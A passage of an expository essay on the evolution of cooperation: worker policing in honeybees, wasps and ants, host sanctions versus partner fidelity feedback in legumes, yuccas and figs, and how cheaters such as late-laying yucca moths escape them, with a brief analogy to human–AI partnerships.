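Workers in an insect colony can police each other by eating each other's eggs. Each worker that does this has ovaries and could lay eggs herself, and no single worker controls the colony's food or the wax cells where the young develop. A legume, by contrast, controls the carbon it withholds from a nodule and could never take the place of the rhizobia it penalizes. An explanation of policing in insects therefore has to account for the behavior of the enforcers as well as that of the workers they restrain.

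In many species with small colonies, such as bumblebees, the queen polices workers by eating their eggs or attacking the workers that lay them. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, she kills up to 70% of the workers' eggs. But a honeybee colony can have 50,000 workers, far too many for one queen to control. Ratnieks points out in *Male Production*, a university lecture, that worker policing does not have this limit. A larger colony has more workers that might lay eggs, but also more that might remove them.

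### Whose sons should a worker rear?

In bees, wasps and ants, a fertilized egg becomes a female, with one set of genes from her mother and one from her father. An unfertilized egg becomes a male, with a single set of genes from his mother. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs and so have sons.

Natural selection can favour helping relatives because relatives carry some of the same genes. Relatedness here means the share of a worker's genes that a male is expected to carry through recent shared descent. A worker could help rear three kinds of males:

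- **Her own son** receives half of her genes, so her relatedness to him is 0.5.
- **The queen's son** is her brother. Half of the worker's genes came from the queen, and he has an even chance of carrying each of those. He has no father, so he carries none of the genes she got from hers. Her relatedness to him is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- **Another worker's son** is her nephew, and her relatedness to him depends on whether the two workers have the same father. A male bee passes his whole set of genes to every daughter, so full sisters share all of their father's contribution and, on average, half of their mother's. Their relatedness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Half-sisters share only the 0.25 through their mother. A son receives half of his mother's genes, so the worker's relatedness to a full sister's son is 0.375, and to a half-sister's son it is 0.125.

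If the queen mated with *n* males and each fathered an equal share of the workers, another worker has a 1/*n* chance of being a full sister. A worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is then

0.375/*n* + 0.125(1 − 1/*n*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

| Males the queen mated with (*n*) | Relatedness to another worker's son | Relatedness to the queen's son | Gain from rearing the queen's son instead |
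|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.1375 | 0.25 | 0.1125 |

When a queen mates with more than two males, a worker does better if the colony rears the queen's sons than if it rears other workers' sons. Honeybee queens mate with 10–20 males, so selection should favour workers that remove each other's eggs. But a worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5 however many males the queen mates with, so selection also favours laying eggs, as long as enough of the eggs survive.

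### What happens to workers' eggs

Ratnieks set out this theory formally in 1988. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) then reported, in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, that workers discriminate strongly against other workers' male eggs. They took worker-laid eggs from colonies without a queen and queen-laid eggs from colonies with one. They placed both kinds in neighbouring cells of the type in which males develop, and put the comb into another colony. Within an hour, workers had removed many of the worker-laid eggs and left the queen-laid ones. All 15 colonies in the study discriminated in this way.

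*Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that in experiments where researchers handled the eggs and usually put them in unrelated colonies, workers killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about half of queen-laid ones. Losing that many queen-laid eggs would make policing very wasteful, but when researchers left queen-laid eggs where the queen had put them, only 9.6% of those in male cells disappeared over two days of the three-day egg stage. The queen can also lay a new egg in an emptied cell, which partly makes up for an egg killed by mistake.

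Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often workers lay in ordinary colonies. He chose four colonies where most workers had a form of an enzyme that their queen lacked. A new egg contains only its mother's forms of the enzyme, so he could recognize many of the workers' eggs. After correcting for the ones he could not recognize, he estimated that workers had laid 2.75% of the male eggs he collected within two hours, but only 0.29% of the ones he collected after a night.

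The share was lower after a night because workers had been removing each other's eggs. When Visscher put worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies, about half of those remaining disappeared every 27 minutes. Allowing for this, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, although his data were consistent with anything from about 4% to 14%. If workers lay 7% of male eggs but produce only 0.1% of adult males, a worker-laid egg is about 75 times less likely than a queen-laid male egg to become an adult.

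Very few workers lay these eggs, perhaps one in 10,000, or three or four in a colony of 35,000. The removal rate must also fall as eggs age, because at the initial rate almost none would survive for three days. Workers may become less selective, or the difference between the two kinds of eggs may fade. Once the eggs hatch, workers no longer distinguish between the larvae.

### Are workers just removing bad eggs?

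Pirk, Neumann and colleagues (2004), in *Egg viability and worker policing in honey bees*, proposed that worker-laid eggs disappear because they are less viable. Workers would then be removing eggs that were unlikely to hatch rather than policing.

Two studies found that worker-laid eggs hatched less often than queen-laid eggs, one found no difference, and one found that queen-laid eggs hatched slightly less often. But even if worker-laid eggs were half as likely to hatch, that would explain only a twofold difference in survival, and the difference in Visscher's colonies was about 75-fold.

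Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, reject the idea that workers remove other workers' eggs because the eggs are dead. If that were the reason, workers would also remove dead eggs laid by the queen, but they do not. Colonies that have lost their queen also usually rear a large batch of workers' sons, so many worker-laid eggs must be viable. These findings suggest that workers respond to who laid an egg, though the findings do not identify the cue they use.

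### Fewer workers try where policing works

A worker is not injured when her egg is eaten, and she can lay another, but laying eggs takes time from other work. If almost none of her eggs survive, selection should favour workers that do not lay at all. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, modelled this effect and called it reproductive acquiescence.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many workers should lay if nobody polices them. Each additional laying worker gets some of her own sons into the colony's brood, but the colony then has one worker fewer and rears fewer young overall. For large colonies in which laying workers do no other work, the stable proportion of laying workers is

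(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*),

where *r* is the average relatedness between workers.

| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness between workers (*r*) | Expected proportion of workers laying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% |

When a honeybee colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40% of workers lay eggs, compared with only 0.01–0.1% in colonies with a queen. Relatedness between workers is therefore much too low to explain why almost all of them refrain when a queen is present.

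Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared nine species of wasps and the honeybee. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where the colony killed a larger share of the workers' eggs. In colonies without a queen, fewer workers laid eggs in species with more closely related workers, as expected if relatedness promotes cooperation. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in those species, probably because policing tends to be weaker in them.

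The comparison covers only ten species, which differ in more than policing. Workers in a colony without a queen also have less to lose by neglecting other tasks, because the colony will soon die. But the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone that policing is one reason workers refrain from laying eggs. Similarly, the fig species with the strongest sanctions have the fewest wasps without pollen.

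### Relatedness is only part of the explanation

Workers may also police each other because their egg-laying makes the colony less productive. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argued that biologists had given this explanation too little weight. In their analysis of 50 species, relatedness had no apparent effect on whether males were the sons of queens or workers.

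A larger comparison by Wenseleers and Ratnieks, which Ratnieks describes in his lecture, did find an effect of relatedness. Workers policed one another in all seven species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of 34 other species. In a separate comparison, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males in 15 species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in 75 species where they were more closely related to other workers' sons.

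This is good evidence that relatedness matters, but in seven species workers police without the expected gain. There is also strong evidence of policing in the hornet *Vespa crabro*, although its queens usually mate only once. With a single mating, by the arithmetic above, replacing a worker's son with a queen's son would lower a worker's relatedness to the males by 0.125, so policing would have to bring some other benefit, such as a more productive colony. In some species, policing workers also cheat by laying eggs themselves. Eating a rival's eggs reduces cheating by others, but it can also make room for their own.

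Neither of the two main explanations for policing easily accounts for the behaviour of the ant *Camponotus floridanus*. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers from large colonies remove worker-laid eggs, while workers from young colonies do not. Relatedness cannot explain this change, because it stays the same as the colony grows. Lost productivity cannot easily explain it either, because worker reproduction would harm a young colony the most.

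Egg destruction may not have evolved mainly as policing in this ant. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* found that workers first laid eggs only about 60 days after losing their queen, and many groups laid none within 160 days. Workers therefore probably lay very few eggs that need policing while their colony has a fertile queen. The paper suggests that the ants may simply destroy any egg unlike those they know.

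### Controlling who becomes a queen

Workers also restrain female larvae by controlling their food. A honeybee larva becomes a queen only if workers rear her in a special large cell and feed her royal jelly. Larvae in ordinary cells get too little food and become workers. Only about 0.01% of female larvae become queens, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers estimate that about 56% would if each could choose what was best for her own genes.

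In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, adults cannot use food to control whether a larva becomes a queen or a worker, because both are the same size and grow up in identical closed cells. Up to 20% of females develop into queens, close to the 20% predicted for a species whose queens mate once. The colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and workers kill the rest soon after they emerge. By then, the colony has already used food to raise them and lost the work they would have done as workers.

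### Policing beyond insects

Policing does not require the family structure of a bee colony. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how groups of competing units, such as the earliest genes, could have become cooperative enough to act as one organism. In his model, individuals can invest resources in suppressing competition within the group. Frank (1996) described it as surprising how readily this behaviour spreads when relatedness is low, a condition that favours policing more than high relatedness does.

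Suppose members of a group compete for shares of its output, and output falls to 1 − *z* when each member puts a fraction *z* of its effort into competing. In a standard model, selection settles at *z* = 1 − *r*, where *r* is relatedness within the group, so output is *r*. Now suppose policing could end the competition but would use up 20% of output.

| Relatedness (*r*) | Output without policing | Output with policing |
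|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 80% |

Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing may use up more of their resources than it saves. Distant relatives have much more to gain from it. But each member uses its own resources to police while the whole group benefits, so policing may not spread even when it would help the group. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) acknowledge in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* that critics argued Frank's assumptions made policing especially likely to evolve.

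Ågren and colleagues use "enforcement" more broadly, for any action that evolved at least partly because it limits selfishness among cooperating partners. The term covers policing, host sanctions and partner choice, as well as mechanisms within a single body. For example, many animal cells with damaged DNA kill themselves before they can become cancerous, and fruit flies in America took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence a selfish piece of DNA called the P element.

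They express the selfishness an individual experiences from its partners as

*y* = Σ *β*ᵢ*z*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is how selfishly partner *i* behaves and *β*ᵢ is how much that partner's behaviour affects the individual. Partner choice reduces *y* by shifting *β* towards better partners, while other kinds of enforcement reduce *z* itself. Suppose an individual has two equally important partners with selfishness of 0.2 and 0.8, which makes *y* 0.5. If it shifts 90% of its interactions to the better partner, *y* falls to 0.26. If it instead makes the worse partner behave as well as the better one, *y* falls to 0.2.

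They also modelled several systems, from early replicating molecules to plants and pollinators. In every model, selfishness could undermine cooperation, and enforcement evolved under a wide range of conditions. This supports their claim that enforcement can arise at any level of life, but the models cannot show how often it has. The real examples come from places where biologists looked for enforcement, as the paper notes. Engelhardt and Taborsky accepted the central claim but objected to using the word "enforcement" so broadly. Ågren and colleagues (2020) rejected that objection in a published reply.

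Relatedness matters as well as enforcement. Ågren and colleagues note that distinct worker castes seem to have evolved only in species whose queens mated once, which made the workers close relatives of the young they reared. Multiple mating evolved later, in species such as the honeybee, and policing helps explain how their colonies stay cooperative although their members are much less closely related.

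### Workers that escape policing

Some workers of the Asian honeybees *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana* avoid policing by laying their eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped removing workers' eggs. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own queen, which ends her policing.

In rare lineages known as anarchistic honeybees, workers reproduce even though their colony has a queen. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* reports that these workers make more of a queen pheromone, and that their eggs carry high levels of chemicals normally found on a queen's eggs. These chemicals presumably help the workers and their eggs escape policing.

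Common wasp workers may find it harder to mimic the smell of a queen's eggs. The same hormone appears to control a wasp's fertility and the chemicals that mark a queen's eggs. A worker that made her eggs smell more like a queen's might therefore start to smell fertile herself, which could provoke other workers. But selection could separate the two traits, and mimicry might then succeed.

The Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, has caused the most damage. Its workers can produce daughters without mating, so a worker that escapes policing can start a line of near-copies of herself. Workers rarely reproduce in Cape colonies with a queen, but some enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, and lay eggs there. The host workers do not remove these eggs, and several can accumulate in a single cell.

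*Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that the reproducing Cape workers do not forage, and that the host colony eventually loses its queen, dwindles and dies. The parasites' offspring can move to other colonies, so the lineage can outlive the host it damages, like a rhizobial strain that leaves an exhausted plant.

Since 1990, these parasites have destroyed thousands of *scutellata* colonies a year, according to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*. The parasites all carry the genetic signature of one ancestral worker, and their lineage has spread over about 275,000 square kilometres of South Africa.

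The host workers have even more to gain by removing Cape eggs than by removing one another's. They share no recent ancestry with the parasites, so every Cape bee they rear uses food that could have gone to a relative. The policing fails because the host workers do not treat the eggs as worker-laid, so the colony feeds the parasites as its own brood.

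## Are these really punishments, and does cooperation need them?

Plants that penalize poor partners seem mostly to be moving resources to wherever they bring the best return, and they do this even when no partner has cheated. This can still favour helpful partners, because a strain whose host stops feeding it leaves fewer descendants and declines, whatever the cause. Some biologists go further and doubt that many partners would gain by cheating at all. They are probably right about some partnerships, but sharing a host with others may give a partner a reason to cheat that it wouldn't have alone.

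### Three explanations

One explanation is that hosts evolved sanctions because partners cheat. Hosts that penalized cheaters did better than hosts that didn't, so the ability spread. If so, the response should be specific to cheating, and should weaken in species whose partners cannot cheat.

Another explanation is that hosts merely stop supplying tissue that brings little return, as they would a damaged root or a fruit with few seeds. *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010) argued that this is enough to keep partners cooperating. The Harvard Gazette's account of their work, *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010), compares a cheating symbiont to infertile soil and a helpful one to a patch of sunlight. A plant invests less in a root that meets poor soil and more in a branch that reaches the light, and it may treat symbionts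 the same way.

A third group of biologists thinks there is often little to punish. Megan Frederickson, who also worked on the 2010 paper, later wrote an article titled *Mutualisms are not on the verge of breakdown*. In 2012, Maren Friesen wrote about aligned fitness, where whatever benefits one partner also benefits the other. If the strains that help a plant most also leave the most descendants, selection will favour them without any special defence by the plant.

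### The contract-theory test

Weyl is an economist, and the 2010 paper borrows its method from the theory of employment contracts. An employer often cannot see how hard somebody works, only the results. Paying more for better results may be enough to keep the worker trying. An employer could also threaten to dismiss anyone caught shirking, even if finding a replacement would cost more than the shirking. That threat works only if the employer is committed to carrying it out at a loss.

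In the biological version, the host is the employer and the symbiont is the worker. Under partner fidelity feedback, the host does whatever is best for its own growth and reproduction, and a symbiont that harms the host suffers as a result. Weyl and colleagues used "host sanctions" only for cases in which the host detects cheating and punishes it at some loss to itself. In the broader sense that covers legumes and figs, both mechanisms would be sanctions.

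The two accounts differ when the plant has no better use for its carbon. Suppose a plant gets 5 units of growth from the carbon it sends to a mediocre nodule. If it could get 8 units by sending the carbon elsewhere, it should cut the nodule off under either account. If the best alternative would bring only 3, a plant that sends carbon wherever it brings the most growth will keep feeding the nodule, while a plant that punishes cheating will cut it off and lose 2 units.

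| Situation | Host that follows its own return | Host that punishes cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The partner gives little, and the host has a better use for the resources | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| The partner gives little, but the host has no better use for the resources | Keeps supplying | Withdraws |
| The partner gives plenty, but the host can get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere | Withdraws | Keeps supplying |
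| Something other than the partner damages the tissue | Withdraws | Keeps supplying |

Most sanction experiments test only the situation in the top row, so they cannot tell the two accounts apart. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) themselves note in *Reply to Kiers et al* that showing that cheaters suffer from the host's response is not enough, because both accounts require it.

The evidence on the other rows favours the view that hosts follow their own return. Legumes shut down their nodules when they get enough nitrogen from the soil, even though the rhizobia at first go on fixing it. According to Shou, yuccas also drop flowers that an experimenter has damaged, even when no moth has laid too many eggs in them. Peas provide a test of the second row that Weyl's team did not have in 2010. The plants starve a mediocre strain when a better one is available, but feed it when the only alternative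 fixes no nitrogen.

The 2010 paper also included a model of hosts and symbionts evolving together, in which costly punishment was unlikely to evolve from scratch. Weyl and colleagues concluded that the published data on legumes and yuccas fitted fidelity feedback but not host sanctions.

The soil-nitrogen test supports this conclusion only weakly. It shows that legumes save carbon when nodules bring them little, but a plant could do that and also respond specifically to cheating. The pea result is harder to reconcile with costly punishment, because a plant that punished poor performance for its own sake should have penalized the mediocre strain in both cases.

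### What the two sides agreed on

In 2011, Toby Kiers, R. Ford Denison and two colleagues, all of whom had studied sanctions, published a critical letter. They described the host's response as an efficient way to distribute resources among partners, with harm to poor symbionts as a side effect. Weyl and colleagues replied that they agreed and had made the same argument, but had called the response fidelity feedback rather than a sanction. In their study of figs with two wasps, Jandér and colleagues also describe the lower fitness of uncooperative symbionts as a by-product of selective allocation. West and colleagues had already assumed in their 2002 model that plants benefit directly when they withhold carbon from poor nodules.

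So neither side was defending the idea that plants harm themselves to discipline bacteria, but they disagreed about how the response originated. *Let the right one in* uses "host sanction" only for a response that evolved from scratch to maintain the mutualism, and "partner fidelity feedback" for one the host already had as a general response to setbacks. *Economic game theory mutualism and cooperation*, a review, considers a pre-existing response the simpler explanation for host traits that selectively penalize misbehaving symbionts.

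Shou doubts that experiments with damaged flowers can settle whether these responses are punishments. If a plant did evolve a way to detect cheaters, the new signal would probably trigger a stress response the plant already had. A yucca might therefore drop a flower that an experimenter has pierced and still have a separate way to detect greedy moths.

Her own solution is to specify the biological unit. At the level of a whole yucca and all its larvae, the plant appears to choose among partners, keeping some and discarding others. For a single flower and its larvae, the same event is fidelity feedback, because the larvae have damaged the flower they depend on and die with it.

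In the 2011 exchange, Weyl and colleagues also questioned the soybean experiment in argon, pointing out that it assumes plants cannot sense nitrogen gas. If they can, the soybeans might have been responding to the missing gas rather than to bacteria that had stopped fixing nitrogen. But peas in ordinary air also form smaller nodules around a mutant bacterium that fixes no nitrogen, so sensing nitrogen gas cannot explain the response in general.

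### When the origin of a response matters

How many descendants a bacterium leaves depends on how much carbon and oxygen the plant supplies, not on why the plant evolved to supply them. If a soybean halves the reproduction of rhizobia that fix no nitrogen, selection against those rhizobia is equally strong whether the response evolved to deal with cheaters or with damaged roots.

The origin of the response could affect how long it lasts. Christian and Bever note that when plants favour good partners, they may remove the variation in partner quality that makes discrimination worthwhile. Once poor partners are rare, a plant gains little from a special mechanism for detecting them, and the mechanism may be lost through selection if it takes resources to maintain. A general response to unproductive tissue would remain useful because roots still grow into poor soil and flowers still get damaged.

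Figs offer some evidence that the risk of cheating shapes the response. If fig trees undersupplied every fig that would produce few seeds, wasps without pollen should do badly in all species. In the Panama experiment, they did badly in the four actively pollinated species but not in the two passively pollinated ones, whose wasps can hardly avoid carrying pollen. The trees may have evolved or kept a strong response only where wasps could cheat. But six species is a small sample, and the two groups may differ in other ways that affect whether larvae survive.

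If fig sanctions evolved from the dropping of unpollinated flowers, a response can begin as a general way to save resources and become more specialized as selection adjusts it to what the wasps do.

### Do partners gain by cheating?

Under the definition by Jones and colleagues, a cheater must both gain from its behaviour and harm its host. In MSUToday's *It's not cheating unless a species gets hurt*, Jones says the group considered advising biologists to drop the word "cheating", because it implies unfairness and fairness is very hard to judge when species trade different resources.

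*Cheaters must prosper* (2015), the review that proposed the definition, found many reports of low-quality partners but very little fitness data showing that any of them were cheaters. Biologists had often measured how much a partner helped its host but not how well the partner itself reproduced.

Successful cheaters should be rare if cheating seldom benefits a partner, but also if host sanctions reliably remove the benefit, so their rarity alone doesn't show that sanctions have little effect. The definition counts only partners that come out ahead after the host has responded. A strain that would gain by fixing no nitrogen, but loses more than that gain to its host's sanction, is not a cheater by this definition, even though only the sanction stops it from being one.

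To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to see what partners do when the host cannot respond. Honeybees come close to such a test, though within one species. Far more workers lay eggs once a colony has lost its queen and policing has stopped. But losing the queen also changes much else in the colony, so the difference is not a clean measure of what policing prevents. An equivalent experiment on legumes would compare how fixing and non-fixing strains reproduce on plants that cannot restrict the supply to individual nodules.

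Some rhizobia seem to cheat their legume hosts, gaining by helping less, though good evidence of this is scarce. Christian and Bever cite a study by Porter and Simms in which strains that benefited the host less were fitter than more cooperative ones.

In other mutualisms, hosts tolerate partners that give nothing back because the hosts lose little. Some bumblebees bite a hole in the base of a flower and drink the nectar without touching the pollen. In *The Hole Truth*, Bronstein, Davidowitz and colleagues (2024) found that bees had robbed 22% of the flowers of a Colorado wildflower, *Corydalis caseana*, in 2014, 64% in 2015 and 70% in 2016. The flowers refill after an insect drains them, and pollinators visit them whether or not they have a hole.

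Bronstein and colleagues report little evidence that plants in general have evolved effective ways to deter nectar robbers, partly because robbing often does the plant almost no harm and sometimes helps it. In some cases, a forager gets more food by pollinating than by robbing.

This is good evidence that a mutualism can survive widespread cheating without sanctions, at least when the host loses only a reward it can easily replace. It is weaker evidence for yuccas, which lose seeds to every extra moth larva, and for legumes, which have to build and feed a nodule before they get any nitrogen from it.

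### Five generations of bacteria on the same plants

If helpful strains usually do best, we should see them take over. Rebecca Batstone and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2020, which The Molecular Ecologist describes in *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows*. They planted five inbred lines of *Medicago truncatula* in soil with two strains of rhizobia, one of which fixed nitrogen more effectively. The lines differed in how strongly they favour better bacteria.

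After each plant finished fruiting, the researchers pulled it up, measured it and sampled some of its nodules. They then put the roots back so that the remaining nodules could break down and release their bacteria. The next plant in that soil came from the same inbred line, so it was nearly identical to the last. The bacteria went through five generations of plants in about a year.

All five plant lines, even the less choosy ones, favoured the better strain, which increased rapidly in the soil. On some lines, it completely replaced the other strain within three generations.

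The researchers also took bacteria from the final generation's nodules and compared them with the original strains, growing each plant with a single strain. On four of the five plant lines, evolution had increased the benefit to both partners. Plants generally grew more and formed more nodules with the evolved bacteria. Both new mutations and differences between the original strains contributed to this. In the bacterial genomes, variants associated with more nodules also tended to be associated with larger plants. Only one variant was significantly associated with more benefit to the bacteria and less to the plant, and it was already present at the start.

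The experimenters planted one new seed each time, so the plants could not evolve, and a plant that grew well did not leave more hosts for its bacteria. Selection for better bacteria must therefore have happened within each plant's lifetime or in the soil between plants. The Molecular Ecologist suggests that plants may put more resources into forming nodules when existing ones are productive. The data could not show whether plants also fed individual nodules according to their output.

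Other experiments point the same way. In an earlier one, a much more diverse set of strains competed over a single generation of *Medicago* plants, and the strains that filled more nodules tended to help the plant more. Quides, Weisberg and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental evolution can enhance benefits of rhizobia to novel legume hosts*, started with rhizobia that gave their new *Lotus* hosts almost no benefit. They alternated growth inside plants with growth in the laboratory, and found that the bacteria could evolve to help more.

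Batstone's experiment is strong evidence that legumes can select for better partners without being especially choosy. It is weaker evidence that cheating gives bacteria no advantage. The two original strains may have differed in more than nitrogen fixation. If the better fixer also survived longer in soil or infected roots more easily, it could have spread on every plant line without any preference by the plants. Also, in the tests that compared evolved and original bacteria, each plant had only one strain, so a free-rider would have had no other strain to exploit.

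### One plant and one fungus

The 2025 model of plants and mycorrhizal fungi, *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, asks whether trade can last with no partner choice or sanctions at all. In the model, one plant and one fungus stay together for life. Each needs both carbon and phosphorus. The plant is good at getting carbon, and the fungus is good at getting phosphorus. In each of ten steps, they gather resources, exchange some and then grow by the amount of whichever resource they have less of:

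plant growth = min(*αX* + *εY*, (1 − *γ*)*X*)

fungus growth = min((1 − *ε*)*Y*, *βY* + *γX*)

Here *X* and *Y* are the sizes of the plant and the fungus. The plant gives away a share *γ* of its carbon, and the fungus gives away a share *ε* of its phosphorus. The plant can also get some phosphorus for itself (*α*), and the fungus can get some carbon (*β*). Negative values of *γ* and *ε* mean that an organism takes resources instead of giving them.

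The researchers let *γ* and *ε* evolve for up to 2,000 generations under 231 combinations of *α* and *β*. Stable mutualism evolved in 66% of the combinations, and in another 8% the partnership alternated between mutualism and parasitism. In about a quarter, no stable exchange existed, and one or both populations died out. Stable mutualism was always possible when both *α* and *β* were 75% or lower, and never when either was 95% or more, so the partnership was most secure when both sides needed it.

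The model's equations show why a fungus may lose by giving less. Suppose neither partner can get the other's resource for itself and both start at size 1. If each gives away half of what it gathers, both grow by half at every step and reach a size of about 58 after ten steps. If the fungus gives only 40% of its phosphorus, it keeps more than it can use. The plant grows more slowly and has less carbon to share, so the fungus reaches a size of only about 43 in the same ten steps.

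This depends on the fungus being the plant's only fungal partner. Suppose two fungi, each of size 0.5, share one plant of size 1. One gives 50% of its phosphorus and the other gives 40%, and the plant gives them half of its carbon, split equally. The study did not model this case, but its growth rules are easy to extend to it.

| Arrangement | Growth of the fungus that gives 50% | Growth of the fungus that gives 40% |
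|---|---|---|
| Each has its own plant | 58-fold | 43-fold |
| Both share one plant | 50-fold | 50-fold |

When two fungi share a plant, the more generous one loses its entire advantage, because the slower plant growth caused by the less generous one hurts both equally. If giving phosphorus took even a little energy, the less generous fungus would do better. In Christian and Bever's model, helping lowers a fungus's birth rate, and the unhelpful fungus always wins if the plant cannot direct carbon to the helpful one.

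*Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* expresses the same problem through relatedness. It gives the benefit that returns to a symbiont, in simplified form, as

*x*(*Rb* + (1 − *R*)*b̄*),

where *b* is how much the symbiont helps, *b̄* is the average for all symbionts, *x* is how much their help benefits the host, and *R* is the relatedness of the symbionts within a host. When *R* is 1, all the return depends on the symbiont's own help. When *R* is 0.1, only a tenth of it does, and the symbiont gets the rest however little it contributes.

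The 2025 paper acknowledges that lifelong pairing seems key to its results and that several partners per host could make the mutualism less stable. The model therefore shows that trade can begin and persist between one plant and one fungus without any defence against cheating, but it does not explain how a plant with many unrelated fungi avoids the tragedy of the commons.

Weyl and colleagues rely on the plant's modular structure to solve this problem. A plant can withdraw resources from one root, flower or nodule and keep supplying the rest, so each symbiont can feel the effects of its own behaviour as if it were the host's only partner. They accept that this fails when symbionts share a module, as when several moths lay eggs in one yucca flower. Fidelity feedback on a shared host therefore needs much the same conditions as a sanction. The host has to be able to treat its parts differently,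 and most partners need a part to themselves.

### Applying the biology elsewhere

The dispute affects how these partnerships can be compared with others, such as the one between people and AI systems. If the comparison is with plants, the side that withdraws should do better by withdrawing, as well as being able to harm the other. A plant's response is not evidence that a threat is credible when carrying it out would hurt the party making it more than giving in would. A poor partner can also be safe simply because nothing better is available.

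A record of good behaviour is also hard to interpret. A partner may cooperate because it gains nothing by cheating, or because others would respond if it cheated. Only the first kind of cooperation will continue if others stop responding to cheating, and observers cannot tell the two apart until then.

When several parties contribute to a common benefit, the comparison also has to account for who gains from each one's help. A single partner may do best by keeping its host healthy, but when ten partners share a host, each may do better by leaving that to the others, even if it depends on the host just as much.

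A host that allocates resources according to its own return does not necessarily reward a partner for behaving well. Rhizobia that fix nitrogen at full capacity still lose their carbon supply when the plant can get nitrogen more easily from the soil.

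## How do cheaters escape sanctions?

Some cheaters act too late for the host to respond. Yucca moths that no longer pollinate lay their eggs in fruit after the plant has dropped most of its flowers. Other cheaters, such as a fig wasp in southern China, live on a host that barely responds. Some rhizobia interfere with the host's control by destroying plant peptides. These cases don't explain why so many soil rhizobia fix little or no nitrogen. Many may simply be badly matched to the plants they infect.

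### Moths that arrive late

Two species of yucca moth, *Tegeticula corruptrix* and *T. intermedia*, lay their eggs in developing fruits, after other moths have pollinated the flowers. Pellmyr, Leebens-Mack and Huth (1996), in *Non-mutualistic yucca moths and their evolutionary consequences*, used the moths' family tree to show that such cheaters descend from pollinators. The cheaters have lost the pollinating behaviour and the mouthparts that other yucca moths use to carry pollen.

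The change probably began with a different way of laying eggs. *Understanding stability in mutualisms* (Segraves 2003) compared two moths that pollinate *Yucca filamentosa*. One pierces the ovary and often damages ovules, which makes the plant more likely to drop the flower. The other, *T. cassandra*, lays its eggs a few tenths of a millimetre deep and damages no ovules, so the plant does not drop flowers that contain many of this moth's eggs. *T. cassandra* lays an average of 6.7 eggs per flower, compared with 2.9 for the first moth.

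Each *T. cassandra* larva eats about 15% of a fruit's seeds, so if all 6.7 eggs produced surviving larvae, they would eat the whole crop. Only 5–11% of the eggs produce surviving larvae, so the expected loss is about 5–11% of the seeds. More eggs survived when Segraves put mesh bags around flowers, which made the air inside slightly more humid. Keeping ants away made no difference. Dry air therefore seems to protect the seeds from this moth where the plant's own response fails.

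Both cheating species evolved independently from moths that laid shallow eggs, according to Smith and Leebens-Mack (2023) in *150 Years of Coevolution Research*. Moths equipped for shallow egg-laying may also have been able to lay in fruit, but a study of *T. cassandra* found only weak support for this idea. Shallow egg-layers also sometimes share a yucca with moths that lay deeper, so a female that skips pollination can still find pollinated flowers for her young.

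Yucca moth larvae usually eat 5–30% of a plant's seeds, but the loss can reach 90%. Cheaters may cause some of the heaviest losses, though researchers have also found heavy losses in yuccas with no known cheaters. A yucca could limit the damage by dropping infested fruit, but keeping the fruit may be its best option. A fruit that has lost 30% of its seeds still has 70% left, and by then the plant may have no later flower to replace it.

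Cheating moths also need pollinators, because an unpollinated yucca produces no fruit for their larvae. If all the pollinators on a yucca turned into cheaters, the plant and the moths could die out together. This may explain why Pellmyr and colleagues found that cheaters are not the closest relatives of the pollinators they live with. Several lines of evidence suggested that the cheaters' ancestors had first moved to a new yucca that another moth could pollinate. Similarly, *Multiple Coexisting Species and the First Known Case of a Cheater* found that the first known cheater among leafflower moths descends from pollinators, but not from the one that shares its plant.

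Nobody has measured whether the cheating yucca moths reproduce more than pollinators, so they may not be cheaters under Jones and colleagues' definition. They may save little time by not pollinating. By one estimate, a pollinating female spends only about 4% of her time collecting and depositing pollen. Another study found that females spend about 25% of their time searching, but this includes searching for flowers in which to lay eggs.

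### A fig tree without effective sanctions

One fig wasp fits the term "cheater" better. *The evolution of parasitism from mutualism in wasps pollinating the fig* (Zhang, Jandér and colleagues, 2021) compares two closely related wasps on *Ficus microcarpa* in Yunnan, China. *Eupristina verticillata* actively pollinates the figs. The other species, still unnamed, has pollen pockets but lacks the leg combs that help pollinators transfer pollen. Figs that this wasp enters produce far fewer seeds, and fewer young wasps leave them to spread the tree's pollen.

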